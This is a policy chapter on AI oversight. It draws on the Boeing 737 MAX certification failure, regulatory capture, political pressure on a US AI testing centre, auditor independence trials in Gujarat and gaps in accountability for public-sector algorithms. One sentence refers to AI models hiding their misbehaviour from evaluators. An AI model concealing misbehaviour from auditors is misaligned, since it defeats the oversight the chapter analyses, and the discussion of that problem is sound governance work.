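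The 737 MAX failure involved flight-control software called MCAS. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made its nose pitch up in one extreme manoeuvre. MCAS corrected this by automatically pushing the nose down. Two sensors measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. On both fatal flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

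Boeing first designed its MCAS software to act only in a sharp, high-speed turn that no normal passenger flight would make. It later extended the software's speed range from 0.6–0.8 times the speed of sound to 0.2–0.8, which includes take-off and landing speeds. In its 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, which settled a criminal case, Boeing admitted that it had disclosed this change only to the FAA staff who judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. It hid the change from the separate FAA group that decides how much extra training pilots need.

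The training group therefore believed that MCAS did not affect ordinary flights. It left the software out of the report that shaped airlines' manuals, and required only a few hours of training on a tablet. Simulator training would have cost airlines far more and made the MAX harder to sell. In November 2016 a senior Boeing pilot saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that he and the colleague then concealed what they had learned. A jury later acquitted the pilot, the only person prosecutors had charged.

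The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, describes other information that did not reach the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One authorised representative agreed. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, although federal guidelines assume a response takes four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings but did not pass them on to the FAA.

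Representatives had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also acknowledged that keeping quiet broke no rule in some of these cases.

Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have attracted closer attention from the FAA. Boeing's judgement therefore helped determine how carefully the FAA checked that judgement. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, although Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. In Leveson's terms, the FAA's process model was wrong. AI laws can create the same problem. Under California's SB 53, for example, each developer sets its own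 thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer that sets them too high may never trigger its strongest safeguards.

### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical new features. The FAA later told Congress that legislators had extended parts of the Act and added annual training for these employees. Boeing also made MCAS less powerful and had it use both sensors, according to Fortune (2024).

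Delegation continues because the FAA still needs manufacturers' knowledge. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general's website lists two as open. These two address gaps that let MCAS through FAA review, one in the handling of new technology in old aircraft designs and the other in the procedures of the group that sets pilot training.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault, so the incident is weak evidence about whether the FAA now checks designs better. Fatal airliner crashes are so rare that it may take many years to find out.

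The same remedy in AI would require a company to report any important change to every office that relied on its earlier description. For example, a developer that gave an agent internet access after government testers had examined it offline would have to tell the testers. The regulator would also need staff who could repeat some of the company's tests, choose others themselves and recognise incomplete answers.

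### How industry influences its regulators

Expert staff are not enough if their managers ignore them. The House Transportation Committee found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's specialists, including one over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed safety concerns would not lead to action, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report problems. The committee called this *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public.

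Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. Transport officials, for example, may meet a company's engineers every week but never meet a passenger. They rely on the company for information and may hope to work for it later. The company also has much more at stake than any individual member of the public. Suppose weakening a rule would earn one company $100 million and cost each of 300 million people $1. The company could profitably spend millions on lobbying for the change, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save $1, even though the public would lose three times what the company gained.

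To find out how this might happen in AI, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The table lists the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby officials and argue for particular policies | 13 |
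| Academic capture | Researchers come to depend on companies, for example for funding | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people whose standing impresses them | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting is especially hard to detect because a company can shape regulation without opposing any rule. Even developers that sincerely ask for regulation may get officials to discuss only the kinds they prefer.

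The counts show which channels experts noticed, not how much influence each has, and seventeen interviews cannot show that capture has occurred. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is an important part of policymaking, and a company that lobbies may be right. Better evidence of capture comes from comparing what officials decided with what their own experts advised, as the House committee did for the FAA.

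Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding that does not come from industry, stricter ethics and transparency requirements, and better access to policymakers for civil society groups. Agencies could also make managers record their reasons whenever they overrule a safety specialist, and send the record to an inspector general.

### Political pressure on the US testing centre

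A public body that keeps industry at a distance is still exposed to political influence. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and is part of the Commerce Department. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

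*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre was already weak. It had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

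Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps its funding. Neither story presents evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The October plan may not explain why the centre stopped publishing, because the centre stopped before the plan became public. But the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to Reuters. The silence is harmful whatever its cause, because outsiders cannot tell whether the centre has found nothing wrong or has found something it is not allowed to publish.

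An elected government should be able to choose what a testing centre works on and how to respond to the results, but not to change the results. Congress could require the centre to publish its findings on a fixed schedule and to send any secret details to a congressional committee. It could also give the director a fixed term, but this may be weak protection because, since 2020, the Supreme Court has strengthened presidents' power to dismiss agency heads.

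### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a motive to please it, because the auditor may lose next year's contract after a damaging report. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports a two-year randomised trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat.

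Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers worked with 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
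- Other technicians visited some plants soon after the auditor and repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but 59 percent did according to independent measurements. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the difference.

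The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The trial introduced several changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors.

Having the government repeat some audits and having a public body assign auditors can reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from an AI developer and expects to lose the contract for three years if it gives an honest but damaging report. Honesty then costs it $3 million. Suppose also that a false report costs the auditor $20 million if the government repeats the audit and exposes it. If the government repeats one audit in ten, a false report costs $2 million on average, so lying is still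 cheaper. If it repeats one in five, the average cost is $4 million, so honesty is cheaper. But if a public body assigns the auditors, an honest report does not cost the auditor a contract, and even occasional repeats are enough to make lying more expensive than honesty.

### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in AI, but the remedy is harder to copy. A government can check an auditor's reading of chimney dust by having a second technician measure it again. It would struggle to pay AI auditors for accuracy, because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model hides its misbehaviour. There are also only a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators with the necessary skills. A public body could still choose at random among those qualified, but the same evaluators would meet the same companies repeatedly.

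Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. Under the White House accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so an honest report might change much less. Even an evaluator that accepts no fee depends on the developer for permission to examine its unreleased models, and the developer can refuse a critic. A legal right of access would help more here than changing how evaluators are paid.

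The trial applies better to audits of AI systems already in use. New York City's hiring law, for example, covers many employers, and its audits produce a ratio that another auditor can recalculate from the same data. The city could assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and repeat some of their audits. These changes would not affect employers that never commission an audit.

Financial auditing has a weaker remedy. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors' work, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

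### When nobody clearly has to act

An honest audit protects people only if someone has to act on it. When several organisations share the work, each can believe that another is responsible. After the 737 MAX crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Boeing had relied on pilots to correct any malfunction of the MCAS flight-control system, but most pilots did not know the system existed. The case is an example of what Kroll and colleagues call kicking the can.

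To learn how this can affect people outside a company, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's public register of its algorithms. They focused on Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules to an applicant's data and advises caseworkers on whether the applicant qualifies. The eight participants were four city employees, two staff from an ombudsman's office, which investigates complaints against the city, and two from civil society organisations. Most of them helped map who controls and informs whom. The researchers then used the maps to carry out STPA, the method Leveson developed.

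In a hypothetical scenario, the Avola program uses out-of-date information and wrongly advises against paying someone benefits. The caseworker trusts the program because it seems only to apply the law. The applicant complains, but the complaint goes back to the same caseworker. If the city doesn't compare complaints, it won't discover that the same fault affects other people or ask the supplier to fix it. The ombudsman learns that the program passed "legal tests" but not what they involved. Going to court requires evidence that nobody has collected.

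The register did little to prevent this. Its entries for two risk assessments each read only "Yes", meaning that someone had done the assessment. The city let the researchers read one of the two, which gave no error rate on the grounds that errors were too marginal to quantify. The researchers found no evidence in it that Avola violated anyone's rights. They studied only one program, and no welfare applicants took part, so the scenario shows how a mistake could go uncorrected but isn't evidence that this has happened.

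*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) explains why a published policy can leave people in this position. The study draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council and 49 documents from 19 American states. North Carolina's policy requires agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but it also states that it creates no enforceable right. An agency that fails to give notice has neglected a duty to the state, and the person affected cannot use the policy to challenge it. People who lose welfare benefits in North Carolina can still appeal under older laws, but they have little reason to question an AI system if they don't know the agency used one.

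Governments can also drop such duties easily. A 2024 federal policy required agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. Its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept the inventories of AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that inventories and public plans may win people's trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision.

North Carolina's House Bill 934, which has not moved since 2025, would assign responsibility badly. If a learned professional made an error while using an AI product, the bill would shield the developer from liability and make the professional solely responsible to the client. This makes some sense, because a doctor knows the patient and should check the product's advice. But in the earlier hospital example, a new version of the chatbot stopped asking for a child's weight. Under the bill, a doctor who relied on that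 version could be liable for a fault that only the developer could correct, and the developer would have less reason to correct it.

Gaikwad and colleagues suggest asking four questions about any AI policy: who is affected, which harms are tracked, where can people complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem? They also suggest comparing the groups a policy names with the people who helped write it. If a policy affects welfare applicants and caseworkers but its drafting committee includes neither, the committee may not learn how the system fails in practice.

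For each hazard, a law could name the organisation that must fix it and give affected people the right to be notified, to receive an explanation and to obtain a correction. Several parties can share liability, but each share should reflect what that party could have known and changed.

### What whistleblowers, courts and civil society add

Boeing's survey of its representatives became public because a whistleblower gave it to the House Transportation Committee. Insiders can reveal what a company has not reported and what an outsider would not think to request. But warnings that stay inside the company may achieve little. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that the pressure to produce aircraft was endangering safety. They met in July, three months before the first crash. Pierson later testified that he said the military would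 stop production over such problems, and he recalled the reply as "The military is not a profit-making organization."

Whistleblowers need legal protection and someone outside the company who can investigate. The protection should cover people who use AI at work as well as those who build it. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers. It does not cover a nurse who reports that a hospital's chatbot is giving dangerous advice, though other laws may.

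Courts can force a company to hand over documents and can punish it for lying. The criminal case against Boeing made internal messages public and secured an admission about MCAS. But courts usually act after the harm, and prosecutors may settle. In May 2024, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had violated its 2021 agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal, and prosecutors later agreed not to pursue the case. American Machinist reported that lawyers for some victims' families called that agreement "unprecedented".

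Civil society groups can ask questions that neither companies nor regulators have considered, and can combine complaints from people who would struggle to bring a case alone. In the Dutch study, their staff asked who had carried out the risk assessments and whether the results still applied to the current version of Avola, but they had no power to demand an answer. Dutch municipal ombudsmen do, because cities must cooperate with their investigations. The two ombudsman staff members were less interested in the program's design than in how it affected people, and one noted that the map contained only one human connection, between the citizen and the caseworker.

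### The case for a clear line

These failures might seem to favour a simpler arrangement in which companies build AI systems and the state checks them. A regulator would not delegate its authority to company employees, sit on standards bodies with companies or accept audits that companies had paid for. In aviation, for example, no one who checked an aircraft would work for its manufacturer, and everyone would know whom to blame for a missed fault.

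When an agency's other goals have conflicted with safety, governments have sometimes moved safety regulation to a separate organisation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US government broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed offshore drilling.

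A clear division of roles did not protect the FAA from capture. Congress removed the promotion of aviation from the agency's duties in 1996, two decades before the FAA approved the 737 MAX. The managers who overruled the agency's specialists were public officials. Some FAA staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS, but the group responsible for pilot training did not. Better communication inside the agency might have helped more than greater distance from Boeing. CAISI is also entirely public, and the threat to its independence comes from the government.

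Strictly separating regulators from companies would also force regulators to either go without much of what companies know or pay to replace it. Mark Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so CAISSI's entire budget would pay for ten.

Another trial in Gujarat, published in 2018, provides some evidence that more state inspection does not always solve the problem. Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections for randomly chosen plants, and compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections were random, and found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants that officials had chosen themselves. The two trials do not directly compare public and private checking, but the first shows that private auditors can be far more honest when the companies they audit neither choose nor pay them.

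This suggests that developers and regulators should separate certain tasks rather than stop working together. A developer can run tests, explain its model and propose safeguards. Someone who does not depend on the developer for pay, promotion or access should decide whether the evidence is good enough. A public body should also repeat enough of the tests to notice when a company misleads it.

The clear line still has an advantage where the state cannot afford that expertise. Officials there who approve a company's evidence are only giving self-regulation the government's approval. A few simple prohibitions may protect people better, because checking whether a hospital uses a banned product takes far less skill than judging whether the product is safe.
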